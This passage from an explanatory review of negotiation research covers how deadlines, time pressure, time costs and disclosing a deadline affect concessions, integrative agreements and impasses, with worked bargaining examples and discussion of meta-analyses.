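In their account of the Taiwanese games, Camerer and colleagues note that most theories do not predict the deadline effect, and cite a 2013 model by the economists William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz as an exception. In that model, one side has private information and the bargainers can't commit to an offer. They reach some deals gradually before the deadline and then a burst of deals at the deadline. The worse the outcome without a deal, the more often the players agree and the larger the share of agreements that come at the deadline.

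A seller with a worse alternative can make more deals, as a simplified last-second offer shows. Suppose Ann is selling a bicycle to Ben, and only Ben knows its value to him, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. If Ann can't sell the bicycle to anyone else, her best final price is 50 dollars, and Ben accepts half the time. If a dealer would pay her 20 dollars, she does better by asking Ben for 60. He then accepts only 40 percent of the time, but she earns 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 dollars on average, compared with 35 if she asks for 50.

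Without the dealer, Ann therefore sells more often in the last second. The lower final price also gives Ben more reason to wait for it, which may be why a larger share of deals comes at the deadline.

In the model, a harsh outcome for failing to agree can leave the players better off on average when the deadline is neither very near nor very far away. The additional deals are then worth more than the losses in the games that still fail. Moving the deadline further away does not steadily improve or worsen the total result.

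If the model is right, experiments that pay nothing for an impasse should produce more agreement and a stronger deadline effect than negotiations where the parties have a good alternative to a deal. The ten-second games can't test this because players always got nothing if they failed to agree. A direct test would keep the time limit the same and vary only what players get without a deal.

### When the deadline itself is uncertain

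In all these experiments, the players knew when time would run out. Outside the laboratory, bargainers may know only roughly how long they have, because a buyer may lose patience or a rival may make an offer first. Rational bargainers may still hold out, as they do in Fanning's model.

Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025) designed an experiment with this kind of uncertainty and registered it that December as *Bargaining and Deadlines*. A buyer and a seller negotiate a price on computers. In some rounds they have exactly 90 seconds. In others, the computer picks the deadline at random from an interval that starts at 90 seconds and is 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds long.

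Waiting is riskier when the interval is short. Suppose Ann and Ben have no deal after 90 seconds. If the interval lasts 2 seconds, there is a 50 percent chance that time runs out in the next second. If it lasts 16 seconds, the chance is about 6 percent. Ann might hold out for a few seconds of the long interval, although the risk rises with each second. With the short one, she would be wiser to settle before 90 seconds, much as she would with a fixed deadline.

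The planned sample is 384 people, divided equally among four conditions. In two conditions, buyers and sellers know only their own value or cost, and in the other two, they know both. One condition in each pair also has a small time cost, which reduces players' earnings the longer they bargain. Each person plays 20 rounds, changes partners every round and faces different deadlines.

Comparing the conditions should show how much private information raises the impasse rate under the same time limit, which the ten-second games could not show. It should also show whether a time cost reduces impasses or only makes agreements come earlier, as the shrinking sum did in the experiments by Güth and colleagues.

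The effect of uncertainty may be harder to isolate. The uncertain deadlines never come before 90 seconds, so they also give the players more time. The longest interval adds 8 seconds on average. If impasses become more common despite the extra time, uncertainty is the likely cause, but if they become less common, the extra time could be the reason. A fixed limit of 98 seconds would help to separate the two effects.

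The study was due to finish by the end of March 2026, but its registry entry contains no results. Khanna's website lists *Timely Negotiations*, a project with the same two colleagues, as work in progress. This may be the same research.

Bochet and colleagues chose their sample size using an earlier experiment with the same task in the same laboratory but without time costs. In that experiment, players failed to agree in about 25 percent of the rounds where a deal could have benefited both sides. They calculate that the new experiment can reliably detect a change of about 8 percentage points in the main comparisons. If a condition raised the impasse rate from 25 to 30 percent, they could easily miss it.

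The same three economists found that removing private information doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021), they had people bargain over several issues at once and gave some of them more information about each other's values and costs. The extra information produced more agreements when there was little to gain from a deal. But when there was a lot to gain, people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair, and the two effects cancelled out.

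## When time pressure softens negotiators and when it hardens them

The same deadline can lead one negotiator to concede and another to hold firm. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have tried to explain the difference by varying what negotiators want, whom they answer to and how tough their opponent is. In many of these experiments, negotiators bargain over several issues instead of a single sum of money.

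### Softer demands as time runs short

In a 1963 book on labour negotiations, Carl Stevens distinguished an early phase, when toughness is the norm, from a late phase, when both sides become more willing to agree. The psychologists Dean Pruitt and J. L. Drews built on this to predict that people under time pressure demand less, concede more and bluff less. Their 1969 experiment, *The effect of time pressure, time elapsed, and the opponent's concession rate*, examined three influences that usually occur together outside the laboratory.

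If Ann lowers her demand in the ninth minute of a ten-minute negotiation, she may be reacting to the time left, the time already spent, or a concession Ben has just made. An experimenter can separate the effects of time left and time spent by giving some people ten minutes and others thirty. After nine minutes, both groups have talked for equally long, but only one is close to the deadline. To control for the opponent's concessions, the experimenter can have the opponent follow the same script in both groups.

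Early evidence supported the prediction. *From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020), a review of the psychologist Peter Carnevale's research, cites a 1970 experiment by Pruitt and Johnson in which negotiators under tight time pressure conceded more and agreed sooner than those without it. Carnevale and his colleagues doubted that every kind of negotiator would respond this way, especially with several issues to settle.

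### When the other side stands firm

A negotiator who has softened may still face an opponent who hasn't. *Matching and mismatching* (Smith, Pruitt and Carnevale, 1982) reports an experiment on how the speed of concessions is affected by time pressure, the opponent's toughness and the negotiator's own limit, which is the worst deal they will accept. Negotiators match when they respond to toughness with toughness and to concessions with concessions. They mismatch when they concede to a firm opponent and hold out against a generous one.

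Suppose Ann and Ben have 30 seconds left to divide 100 dollars. Ann is asking for 60 and Ben for 65, and Ben hasn't changed his demand for five minutes. If Ann matches his firmness, they reach no deal. If she mismatches by giving way, she gets 35 dollars. That is better than an outside option of 20 dollars but worse than one of 40, and with the better option she should refuse however little time is left. Earlier in the negotiation she has more reason to match, because giving way then would teach Ben that standing firm works.

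When Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled earlier studies, they found that time pressure increased concessions and cooperation, but less so when the opponent was inflexible and used tough tactics. On average, then, time pressure seems to help less than Ben might hope.

### Four things a negotiator can do

Under Pruitt's strategic-choice model, time pressure could either soften or harden negotiators. A negotiator can give way, press the other side to give way, look for a trade that suits both, or do nothing for the moment. A close deadline makes doing nothing less attractive, so people turn to whichever of the other three looks most likely to get them an acceptable deal in the time left. Which one that is depends on the negotiator and the situation.

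Mediators seem to respond to deadlines in a similar way. In an experiment by Carnevale and Donald Conlon, described by Putnam and colleagues, mediators had a deadline at the end of six rounds. As it approached, they relied less on inaction and on looking for solutions that suited both parties, and more on pressuring the parties and offering them compensation for conceding.

The model is easy to fit to a known result, because it can explain concessions by saying that negotiators thought giving way was feasible, and impasses by saying that they thought pressing the other side was. A proper test has to predict beforehand which outcome time pressure will produce, using something the experimenter knows about the negotiators, as two experiments did.

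### Cooperative and self-interested negotiators

Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, varied how much time people had for an integrative negotiation. They compared individualistic negotiators, who pursued their own interests, with cooperative ones.

As predicted, high time pressure led to impasses and poor results only among the individualistic negotiators, who became more competitive, kept their aspirations high and exchanged less information. The cooperative negotiators became more cooperative under time pressure and lowered their aspirations, and they did well with or without it. In terms of the strategic-choice model, each group did more of what it was already inclined to do. Putnam and colleagues add that in this line of research, individualistic negotiators under time pressure talked more about themselves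 and committed themselves to positions.

A lack of information does a lot of harm when negotiators have several issues to settle. For example, Ann is building a kitchen for Ben, and they have to agree on a delivery date and the length of the guarantee. Each can see only their own points.

| | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in six weeks | 60 | 0 |
| Delivery in four weeks | 30 | 10 |
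| Delivery in two weeks | 0 | 20 |
| One-year guarantee | 20 | 0 |
| Two-year guarantee | 10 | 30 |
| Three-year guarantee | 0 | 60 |

If Ann and Ben meet in the middle on both issues, they get 40 points each. If Ann gets her six weeks and Ben gets his three-year guarantee, they get 60 each. A pair that never finds this trade loses a third of the points it could have had, and neither person will notice.

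Missing the trade can also cause an impasse. Suppose Ann could earn 50 points by working for another customer, and Ben could get 50 by hiring another builder. Of the nine possible deals, only the trade gives both of them more than 50. If they know nothing about each other's priorities, they could easily conclude that no deal is worth making.

Ann and Ben can find the trade with one honest sentence each, if she says that she cares most about the date and he says that he cares most about the guarantee. This may be why a short limit did so little harm to cooperative negotiators. A self-interested Ann has a reason to keep quiet, because once Ben knows how badly she needs the six weeks, he can pretend that he needs the kitchen soon and ask for something in return. With plenty of time, two guarded negotiators can still discover the trade by trying out different packages, but a tight limit takes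 away that chance.

The experiment doesn't prove that silence caused the poor results, because individualistic negotiators under time pressure also competed harder and refused to lower their aspirations. Either could have led to an impasse even if both sides had had full information.

### Answering to constituents

Roth's players represented only themselves, so his experiments couldn't show how time pressure affects negotiators who have constituents. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, tested this by comparing negotiators who had to answer to constituents with negotiators who did not, under both high and low time pressure.

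They designed a negotiation with the payoffs of a game of chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if both stand firm. Suppose Ann and Ben get 50 dollars each if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 dollars and the other gets 80. If both stand firm, they get nothing. Ann would like to stand firm, but if she is sure that Ben will, she should give way, because 20 dollars is better than nothing.

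When time was short, people negotiating only for themselves competed less, and more of them reached agreement. Those representing constituents competed more, and more of their negotiations ended in impasse. Mosterd and Rutte had predicted that the effect of time pressure would depend on accountability, so their study is a second real test of the idea that negotiators in a hurry do whatever their situation allows.

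Constituents can make a negotiator less willing to give way. Suppose Ann represents a sports club whose members will blame her if she gives way and her opponent, Ben, doesn't, and she minds the blame as much as losing 30 dollars. If Ben stands firm, giving way is worth 20 − 30 = −10 dollars to her, so she prefers no deal. If Ben gives way, she gets 80 dollars by standing firm and only 50 by giving way too. She therefore stands firm whatever he does. If Ben's own club would blame him in the same way, he also stands firm, and they both get nothing. With a few more hours, they might find a compromise that both could defend to their members.

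Constituents may make negotiators less cooperative just by watching them, even without the power to punish them. Putnam and colleagues describe experiments in which negotiators made more threats, argued more and tried harder to raise their own status when their constituents could watch. Being watched reduced cooperation even when the constituents did not hold the negotiators responsible for the settlement.

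Negotiators without constituents don't always soften under time pressure, though. The Turkish students in Karagözoğlu and Kocher's experiment bargained for their own money and still failed to agree far more often with 90 seconds than with ten minutes. A supporter of the strategic-choice model could reply that the quiz had given the students claims they were unwilling to drop, so pressing those claims looked better than conceding. But that explanation is post hoc, and 90 seconds may also have been too short for any of the strategies to work.

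### Quick judgements about the other side

In the strategic-choice model, time pressure changes how negotiators use what they know about the situation. It can also affect how much they learn. Carsten De Dreu's *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies of how people process information when they have to hurry. It traces the effects to a stronger need for cognitive closure, which is the wish to reach a definite answer, even a poor one, and stop thinking.

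In the first study, negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. If Ann knows only that Ben is a lawyer, for example, she may expect a hard bargainer and set her demand accordingly. With more time, she would probably pay more attention to what he does.

The second study looked at fixed-pie perception, the belief that the other side wants exactly the opposite of what one wants oneself, and wants it just as much. In the kitchen example, Ann would assume that delivery time is worth 60 points to Ben and the guarantee only 20. Every possible deal would then seem to be worth 80 points in total, so she would see nothing to gain from a trade. Ann would see the deal that really gives them 60 points each as 60 for her and 20 for Ben, and she may never suggest it because she expects him to refuse.

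If Ben keeps returning to the guarantee and hardly mentions the date, Ann might realise that she has misjudged him. But negotiators under high time pressure were less likely to revise such unfounded beliefs during the negotiation, so they reached less integrative agreements.

These findings fit the strategic-choice model only if negotiators choose strategies by how feasible they seem, even when that judgment is wrong. Someone who believes that no trade exists will not spend the last two minutes looking for one. The findings also suggest a different remedy, because Carnevale and Lawler's individualistic negotiators told each other too little, whereas De Dreu's hurried negotiators made too little use of information available to them. An experiment could separate the two problems by showing both players the full table of points before the clock starts, since any remaining loss under time pressure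 could not come from a lack of shared information.

De Dreu (2014) later argued that reaching integrative agreements is mentally taxing, and that institutions can help by providing calm, low-pressure settings. That seems sensible for negotiators who start out suspicious of each other. But Carnevale and Lawler's cooperative negotiators did well under time pressure too, so a shared aim may help some people as much as extra time.

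### Getting stuck early

More time also gives people more opportunity to get stuck. Fieke Harinck and De Dreu, in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), found that temporary impasses early in a negotiation were more common under low time pressure than under high.

The experiment compared negotiations about interests with negotiations about values. If Ann and Ben run a café together, they have conflicting interests when both want the early shift, and conflicting values when one of them thinks it wrong to serve meat. In negotiations about interests, the deadlocks were useful. People who got stuck early had shown little integrative behaviour before, but they showed a great deal afterwards. This change did not happen in negotiations about values.

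Joint results were higher for interests than for values, particularly when time pressure was low. The late change of approach accounted for this pattern. In the kitchen example, Ann might begin by insisting on six weeks and a one-year guarantee, and Ben on two weeks and three years. After several refusals, they may see that insisting isn't working and start to ask which issue matters more to the other. If they had only a few minutes, they might settle halfway without arguing and take 40 points each.

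Much of this agrees with the strategic-choice model. People with time to spare can stand firm at first and try something else if that fails. But the model alone does not explain the values condition, where negotiators had just as much time and did not change their approach. Perhaps they saw nothing to trade, since few people would give up a principle for a better shift.

The result also shows that judging negotiations halfway through can mislead anyone comparing time limits. At that point, the hurried negotiators had fewer deadlocks, but those with more time to discuss their interests ended up with better deals.

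### Small concessions, anger and impasse

Negotiators who become more competitive tend to concede less. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, measured how the other side reacts, without varying the time limit. Their 173 participants, most of them students in Germany, each played a company that wanted to buy a factory and negotiated the price in an online chat. They thought the seller was another participant, but it was the experimenter following a script.

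The buyer could build a new factory for 30 million euros, and the seller had another offer of 12 million, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. The buyer opened at 11 million and the seller at 31 million, and the negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round the buyer made an offer, and the seller then conceded either as much as the buyer just had or a quarter of it. If the buyer went from 11 to 15 million, the seller came down to 27 million or to 30 million. The seller also stated both concessions side by side, which made any imbalance easy to see.

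There were four patterns of concessions. The price column below is an invented example of the seller's final price if a buyer raised the offer from 11 million to 20 million, by 1.5 million each round. The ratings are averages after rounds two, four and six. Anger is rated from 1 to 5, and the belief that the seller did not want a deal is rated from 1 to 7.

| Seller's concessions | Impasses | Final price in the example | Buyer's anger | Belief that the seller did not want a deal |
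|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the buyer's throughout | 6 of 43 (14%) | €22.0m | 1.52, 1.49, 1.71 | 2.35, 2.17, 1.95 |
| A quarter for three rounds, then equal | 14 of 43 (33%) | €25.4m | 1.96, 2.13, 1.70 | 3.59, 3.29, 2.60 |
| Equal for three rounds, then a quarter | 13 of 43 (30%) | €25.4m | 1.62, 1.90, 1.97 | 2.15, 2.41, 2.53 |
| A quarter throughout | 30 of 44 (68%) | €28.8m | 2.04, 2.40, 2.53 | 3.76, 4.27, 4.28 |

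By the second round at the latest, every buyer had an offer better than building a new factory. A buyer who cared only about price would never have walked away, yet more than a third of negotiations ended in impasse. In the example, a seller who always concedes a quarter leaves the buyer a gain of 1.25 million out of the 18 million between the two outside options. That is 7 percent, a share that responders in ultimatum games usually refuse. A seller who concedes equally leaves the buyer 44 percent.

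Mertes and colleagues wanted to know whether buyers objected to the poor terms or to the seller's failure to return their concessions. To separate these, they used two mixed patterns in which the seller gave away similar amounts (6.6 and 7.3 million euros on average), but only one pattern began with three unequal exchanges. Buyers rated the seller in that pattern as more competitive, but the impasse rates were almost the same. Mertes and colleagues conclude that the loss of value matters more than the broken norm. With 43 people per group, however, they could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. The evidence that the mixed patterns were worse than equal concessions is also fairly weak, since the difference between 30 and 14 percent is significant only in a one-sided test.

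The effect of conceding a quarter throughout is much clearer. Buyers who faced this pattern grew angrier and more convinced that the seller did not want a deal. Each reaction accounted for part of the rise in impasses when Mertes and colleagues analysed it separately, but neither did so reliably when they analysed both together, perhaps because the two usually occurred together. They also did not assign anger at random, so some buyers may have become angry because they already expected to walk away.

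Walking away also cost the buyers nothing, because each received 15 euros whatever the outcome, and the instructions gave them full authority to choose their alternative. The experimenters wanted people not to feel obliged to agree, but this setup probably made impasses more common than they would be among people bargaining for their own money. The Turkish students, for example, had much stronger reasons to accept a poor offer.

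The seller who began with small concessions and then became generous shows how a time limit could matter. Buyers' anger rose until the fourth round and then fell, and they became less doubtful about the seller's intentions. But for the first three rounds, this seller behaved the same way as the one who never conceded more than a quarter. If the negotiation had ended there, buyers could not have told the two apart. A negotiator who plans to open tough and soften later needs enough time to make the change and for the other side to notice it and calm down.

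A hurried negotiator can also give the wrong impression. Mertes and colleagues point out that people tend to blame behaviour on a person's character or intentions and overlook the circumstances, which are harder to see. If Ben has a train to catch and answers Ann's three careful proposals with one curt refusal, she may decide that he never wanted a deal. Mertes and colleagues suggest that tough negotiators should say outright that they want an agreement, although their study, which used a scripted seller, did not test whether this helps.

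## Whether to reveal a deadline

If Ben told Ann about his train, she would know that his reply was curt because he was in a hurry, not because he was hostile. Many negotiators would still keep such a deadline to themselves. *Business negotiation strategies*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of Jane, who is selling her car because she will soon move overseas. Her instinct may be to hide the date, since buyers who know it might wait until the last moment in the hope of a bargain.

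The negotiator Herb Cohen drew a similar lesson from a trip to Japan, where he told a supplier about his deadline and later felt he had conceded too much. Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator, thinks Cohen was wrong to blame the disclosure. Rise With Drew's *how the threat of no deal strengthens our position* recounts Voss's argument that the supplier would also have been left without a deal if Cohen had flown home without one. One side's final deadline ends the negotiation for both, yet negotiators tend to see their own deadline as a weakness only for themselves.

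### Why a time cost is different

Unlike a deadline, a time cost can fall on only one side. Suppose Ben has no train to catch, but a taxi is waiting for him outside at 3 dollars a minute. Ten minutes of stalling costs him 30 dollars and Ann nothing. If Ann knows about the taxi, she can keep asking for a little more, and Ben may agree rather than pay the driver to keep waiting.

Esade therefore advises negotiators to reveal final deadlines but hide how much delay harms them, unless it harms them less than the other side assumes. In the 1970s, Vietnamese delegates to peace talks with the United States in Paris reportedly signaled that delay would do them little harm by taking a two-year lease on a house, while the Americans had booked an expensive hotel.

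The two kinds of time pressure can be hard to separate. If Jane still has her car on the day she leaves, she may have to take a dealer's low price, while the buyer can look at another car the next week. Losing the deal therefore hurts her more than the buyer. Telling the buyer about her move might also reveal that she has no good alternative. She could reveal less by saying only that the car is for sale until Friday.

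### What negotiators expect from a deadline

In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004), negotiators who credibly communicated a final deadline tended to do better than those who kept it secret. Even experienced negotiators expected that revealing a final deadline would push them into premature concessions and so help the other side. The Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* describes this research.

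If buyers and sellers both expect a deadline to help the other side, at least one of them is wrong about the price. Suppose they would settle on 50 dollars without a deadline. The seller may fear that a deadline will lower the price to 45, and the buyer may fear that it will raise the price to 55, but it can't do both. Both could still be right to expect to earn less, because a deadline can cause an impasse. In the Turkish experiment, the 90-second limit reduced both players' average earnings.

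Moore's finding concerns people who already have a deadline and must decide whether to mention it. It doesn't show that having a deadline is an advantage, and Ben might do better still if he could take a later train.

### How secrecy can cost the person who has the deadline

The proposed explanation is that people pace their concessions to fit the time they think they have. Suppose Ben must leave in ten minutes, but Ann thinks they have an hour to divide 100 dollars. Each starts by demanding 80 dollars and plans to come down steadily to 50 by the end. Ben therefore lowers his demand by 3 dollars a minute, and Ann lowers hers by 50 cents.

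| Minutes gone | Ben's demand | Ann's demand if she doesn't know | Ann's demand if she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 5 | $65 | $77.50 | $65 |
| 10 | $50 | $75 | $50 |

Ann doesn't know about Ben's train, so she is still asking for 75 dollars when he has to go, and he must accept 25 or leave with nothing. If he had told her, she would have conceded as fast as he did, and they would have split the money equally.

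Secrecy also makes an impasse more likely. Ann might have accepted 50 dollars at the deadline, but she doesn't know it has arrived, and Ben may be too annoyed to accept 25. The Program on Negotiation lists a lower risk of impasse and faster concessions as the two main benefits of disclosure.

The example probably overstates how much an uninformed opponent concedes. Turkish pairs given 90 seconds made nearly all their concessions in the second half, so Ann, who thought she had an hour, might have conceded nothing in the first ten minutes.

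An informed opponent could also hold firm until the last moment, as Jane fears. That risk is greatest when only the opponent can make offers, as in the reverse ultimatum game, where the deadline helped the side that made the last offer. When both sides can make offers, Ann takes a risk by waiting, because she loses her share too if Ben leaves. Moore's results suggest that the opponent's faster concessions usually outweigh the risk of revealing a deadline, but this could differ with an opponent who is used to exploiting deadlines.

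### Making a deadline believable

If announcing a deadline improves the terms, people without a deadline have a reason to invent one. A listener who suspects this may ignore a real deadline, which is why the Program on Negotiation stresses credible communication. Ben, for example, could show Ann his ticket to prove that his deadline is real.

Its main example is the 1998–99 lockout in the National Basketball Association. The team owners stopped preparations for the season when the labour agreement ran out on June 30, and both sides lost hundreds of millions of dollars over the next six months. The owners then announced that they would cancel the rest of the season if there was no deal by January 7. The two sides agreed early on January 6, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. If the owners had kept the date secret, the players' union could have expected talks to continue after it.

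This case shows why a deadline puts pressure on the other side only if they know about it, but it is weak evidence that revealing a deadline brings better terms. The owners chose their date and used it as a threat, whereas Ben can't choose when his train leaves. The owners may have won good terms because losing the season would have hurt them less than it would have hurt the players.

Setting a deadline can still help against an opponent who gains from delay. Some car salespeople draw out a negotiation so that the buyer feels too invested to leave. A buyer can counter this by saying at the start that they have only an hour to reach a deal. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Get Time on Your Side*, Moore found that even an arbitrary final deadline curbs stalling.

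### Disclosure with a weak outside option

In *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (2008), Gino and Moore questioned the conventional advice to hide a deadline, especially when one's position is weak. The experiment, as summarised in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, varied the time pressure on the negotiators, whether that pressure was known, and the quality of each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Negotiators benefited from revealing their final deadlines whether their BATNAs were strong or weak.

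The result is plausible if outside options mainly set the bargaining zone and revealing a deadline mainly affects how fast people move within it. A buyer who thinks there is a month left to bargain over Jane's car has little reason to raise an offer this week, whether a dealer would give her 3,000 dollars for it or 3,600.

But there are reasons to be careful with the data. In 2025, Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors is a project in which her co-authors record whether she was involved in collecting the data for their joint work. Moore writes on its page for the 2008 paper, last updating his message on 1 June 2024, that Gino conducted the study and collected and analysed the data. He links to the original materials and data, but neither reports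 a problem with the data nor vouches for them.

Because the data are public, other researchers can check whether the published results follow from them and look for signs of tampering. Finding no problems would not fully prove that the file records what the participants did. However, Moore's statement is not evidence that the data were fabricated. The 2008 result is best treated as a hypothesis until an independent team repeats the experiment.

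Doubts about the 2008 data mostly affect the claim that disclosure helps negotiators with weak outside options. Moore is the sole author of the 2004 paper, so the more general case for disclosure does not depend on Gino's data. Advice articles add little independent support because they tend to draw on the same research. Esade's article, for example, lists Gino and Moore among its main sources.

### Secret deadlines between rational bargainers

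Economic theory predicts a much harsher outcome when deadlines are secret. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, model two software agents that divide a fixed amount. Each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know, and either can make or accept an offer at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

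A simplified example shows why bargainers with secret deadlines can't settle on an equal split earlier. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars, and each has a secret deadline that is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 60 minutes. If both wait, the one with the later deadline gets all the money. If Ann's deadline is in 45 minutes, she will outlast Ben three times out of four, so waiting is worth 75 dollars to her on average. If her deadline is in 15 minutes, waiting is worth 25 dollars.

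Suppose Ann offers an equal split at the start. Ben can work out that her deadline is less than 30 minutes away, because otherwise she would prefer waiting to taking 50 dollars. If his own deadline is more than 15 minutes away, he has a better than even chance of outlasting her, so he refuses.

Ann can foresee his reasoning. If Ben accepts, his deadline must be less than 15 minutes away, so she does better to wait unless hers is less than 7.5 minutes away. An offer is then an even clearer sign of a short deadline, so Ben accepts only if he has less than 3.75 minutes. Each further step of reasoning halves the time again, until neither of them would offer or accept an equal split. Other divisions fail for the same reason.

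Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases impatience and dislike of risk do not affect what an agent earns. Those traits normally weaken a bargainer, but in these cases only the order of the deadlines matters.

In theory, any hint of a short deadline encourages the other side to hold out, which seems to support Jane's instinct, but revealing the exact deadline can have a different effect. From an offer, Ben can infer only that Ann's deadline is probably early, not when her time is about to run out. If she tells him the exact moment and he believes her, he knows when he too will lose everything. They then share one known deadline, as Roth's players did, and almost any division can be an equilibrium. Ann might still end up with nothing, but she gets nothing anyway if she keeps her deadline secret and it comes first.

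If disclosure led to an equal split in this example, Ann would gain on average by revealing a deadline less than 30 minutes away. If her deadline were later, she would do better to say nothing. The advice to reveal a deadline therefore suits people who expect theirs to come first, who are probably also the most tempted to hide it.

People are unlikely to behave exactly as the model predicts. Responders in ultimatum games often refuse small shares, so someone whose secret deadline arrives may prefer leaving with nothing to conceding everything. Secret deadlines could then cause impasses, whereas the model's agents always reach a deal.

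### Correcting the belief before bargaining

The belief that a deadline hurts oneself more than the other side may depend partly on how researchers ask about it. In *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, Au and Lau (2015) suspected that estimating the final price first gets people thinking about their own result, so they then judge the deadline from that point of view. In their first study, participants read about a negotiation, and the misperception disappeared when they rated the deadline's general influence before estimating the price.

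In the second study, Au and Lau manipulated the misperception and then had pairs negotiate under a tight deadline. Without the misperception, the two sides' reservation prices (the worst prices they would accept) were closer together, but the impasse rate and the final price did not change.

One possible reason is that people don't always keep to the limits they set beforehand. A seller who planned to refuse anything under 60 dollars may take 55 with five seconds left. A modest effect on impasses could also have gone undetected, since impasse rates are hard to estimate precisely without many pairs.

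The result fits the idea that the misperception harms negotiators by leading them to keep their deadlines secret. Both negotiators in each of Au and Lau's pairs faced the same deadline, so the misperception could not leave one of them unaware of it. A more direct test would give one negotiator in each pair a private deadline, correct the misperception in half of the pairs, and let that negotiator decide whether to reveal the deadline.

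## What the meta-analyses found and why later results differ

A single experiment on time pressure uses one task and a few time limits, so its result may not hold for others. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between them. It expresses each result as an effect size, a shared measure of how strongly a treatment changed an outcome, so that researchers can compare experiments with different tasks and scales.

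Two meta-analyses from the 1990s found that time pressure makes negotiators concede more, and one found that it also makes agreement more likely. The Turkish experiment seems to contradict the finding about agreement, because impasses rose from 4.5 to 31.4 percent under the shorter limit. Schweinsberg and colleagues also cite Moore's 2004 paper for the claim that more time pressure produces more impasses.

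### Time pressure and compromise

*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1994) pooled 25 years of published bargaining experiments to compare nine influences on how much negotiators compromise and how long they take. The four strongest were time pressure, whether negotiators took a cooperative or competitive view of the situation, how they had prepared, and how far apart they started. Druckman's 1993 working paper of the same title, which compared eight influences using more than 70 experiments, gives the results study by study.

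Druckman expressed each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if time pressure makes no difference and approaches 1 as the difference between conditions grows relative to the variation within them. Most experiments reported an *F* statistic, which is based on the same comparison. With two conditions, *r* = √(*F*/(*F* + *df*)), where *df*, the degrees of freedom, is slightly less than the number of people or pairs. For example, one of Carnevale and Lawler's measures had an *F* of 6.56 with 40 degrees of freedom, which gives an *r* of 0.38.

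Time pressure had its largest effect on how quickly negotiators agreed. Across four experiments, the correlation averaged 0.43, higher than for any other influence. Across five experiments, time pressure's correlation with yielding, which includes concessions and stated willingness to compromise, averaged about 0.37. At that correlation, if concessions follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 negotiators under high time pressure concede more than the median for the whole experiment, compared with 35 under low time pressure.

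Preparation and a cooperative or competitive view had the strongest influence on yielding, each with an average effect of 0.39. Representing a group had an average effect of only 0.24, although an earlier review by Blake and Mouton had treated group membership as the main reason for tough bargaining.

The five experiments on yielding created time pressure in very different ways. Three of them (Pruitt and Drews; Smith, Pruitt and Carnevale; and Carnevale and Lawler) belong to the research on when negotiators soften. The other two are by Hamner (1974) and by Yukl and colleagues (1976).

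| Experiment | High time pressure | Low time pressure | Average *r* for yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Pruitt and Carnevale | 45 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.54 |
| Pruitt and Drews | Likely to end after few offers | Likely to end after many offers | 0.44 |
| Carnevale and Lawler | 5 minutes, with a reminder every minute | 25 minutes, with a reminder every 5 minutes | 0.33 |
| Hamner | 20 rounds, and a 5 percent penalty for each extra round | 30 rounds, no penalty | 0.27 |
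| Yukl and colleagues | Points lost for every minute | No points lost | 0.27 |

The largest effect came from comparing a 45-second limit with a 90-second one, but the Turkish experiment used 90 seconds as its short limit. The same limit can therefore count as "low time pressure" in one experiment and "high time pressure" in another, so an average across experiments does not describe the effect of any particular limit.

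Druckman suggests that the 45-second limit had such a strong effect partly because participants' pay depended on what they earned in the bargaining. Yukl's participants all had 30 minutes and were not competing directly for money. But Hamner also paid people according to their earnings and found an effect no larger than Yukl's, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

Druckman also compared the experiments with a simulated conference on industrial emissions, in which scientists and diplomats played national delegates. Participants rated time pressure as a fairly weak influence on their own flexibility. Druckman suggests that time pressure may matter more in laboratory tasks, where only short-term payoffs are at stake, than in diplomacy, where people must also consider long-term relationships. The participants may also have misjudged what influenced them. The conference can't show which explanation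 is right, because the deadline in its final stage coincided with other changes, such as lighter media coverage and a mediator's proposal.

None of these correlations shows how often negotiators reached agreement. A person can concede more than usual and still end up without a deal.

### More concessions and more agreement

Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined different forms of time pressure and found that high pressure made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often than low pressure did. They also found four conditions that changed the strength of these effects.

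Time pressure changed negotiators' strategy more when the deadline was near. A negotiator with nine minutes left of a ten-minute limit may hardly think about the deadline, so her early demands are weak evidence of how she will respond to it. *Time-Pressured Negotiations*, a 2024–25 law review article by Abramson, repeats a more precise claim that 80 percent of concessions come in the last 20 percent of the time. Abramson's source is an article on a negotiation training website, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

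The effect on strategy was also stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones. If Ann and Ben are haggling only over a price, either can concede by naming a new number. If they also have to settle a delivery date and a guarantee, they need some idea of what the other person wants to make a useful concession, and hurried people may not find this out. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, ultimatum players looked up an average of 1.66 pieces of information per decision under high time pressure and 2.21 under low pressure. They had only a second or two for each decision, though, so the figures may not apply to longer negotiations.

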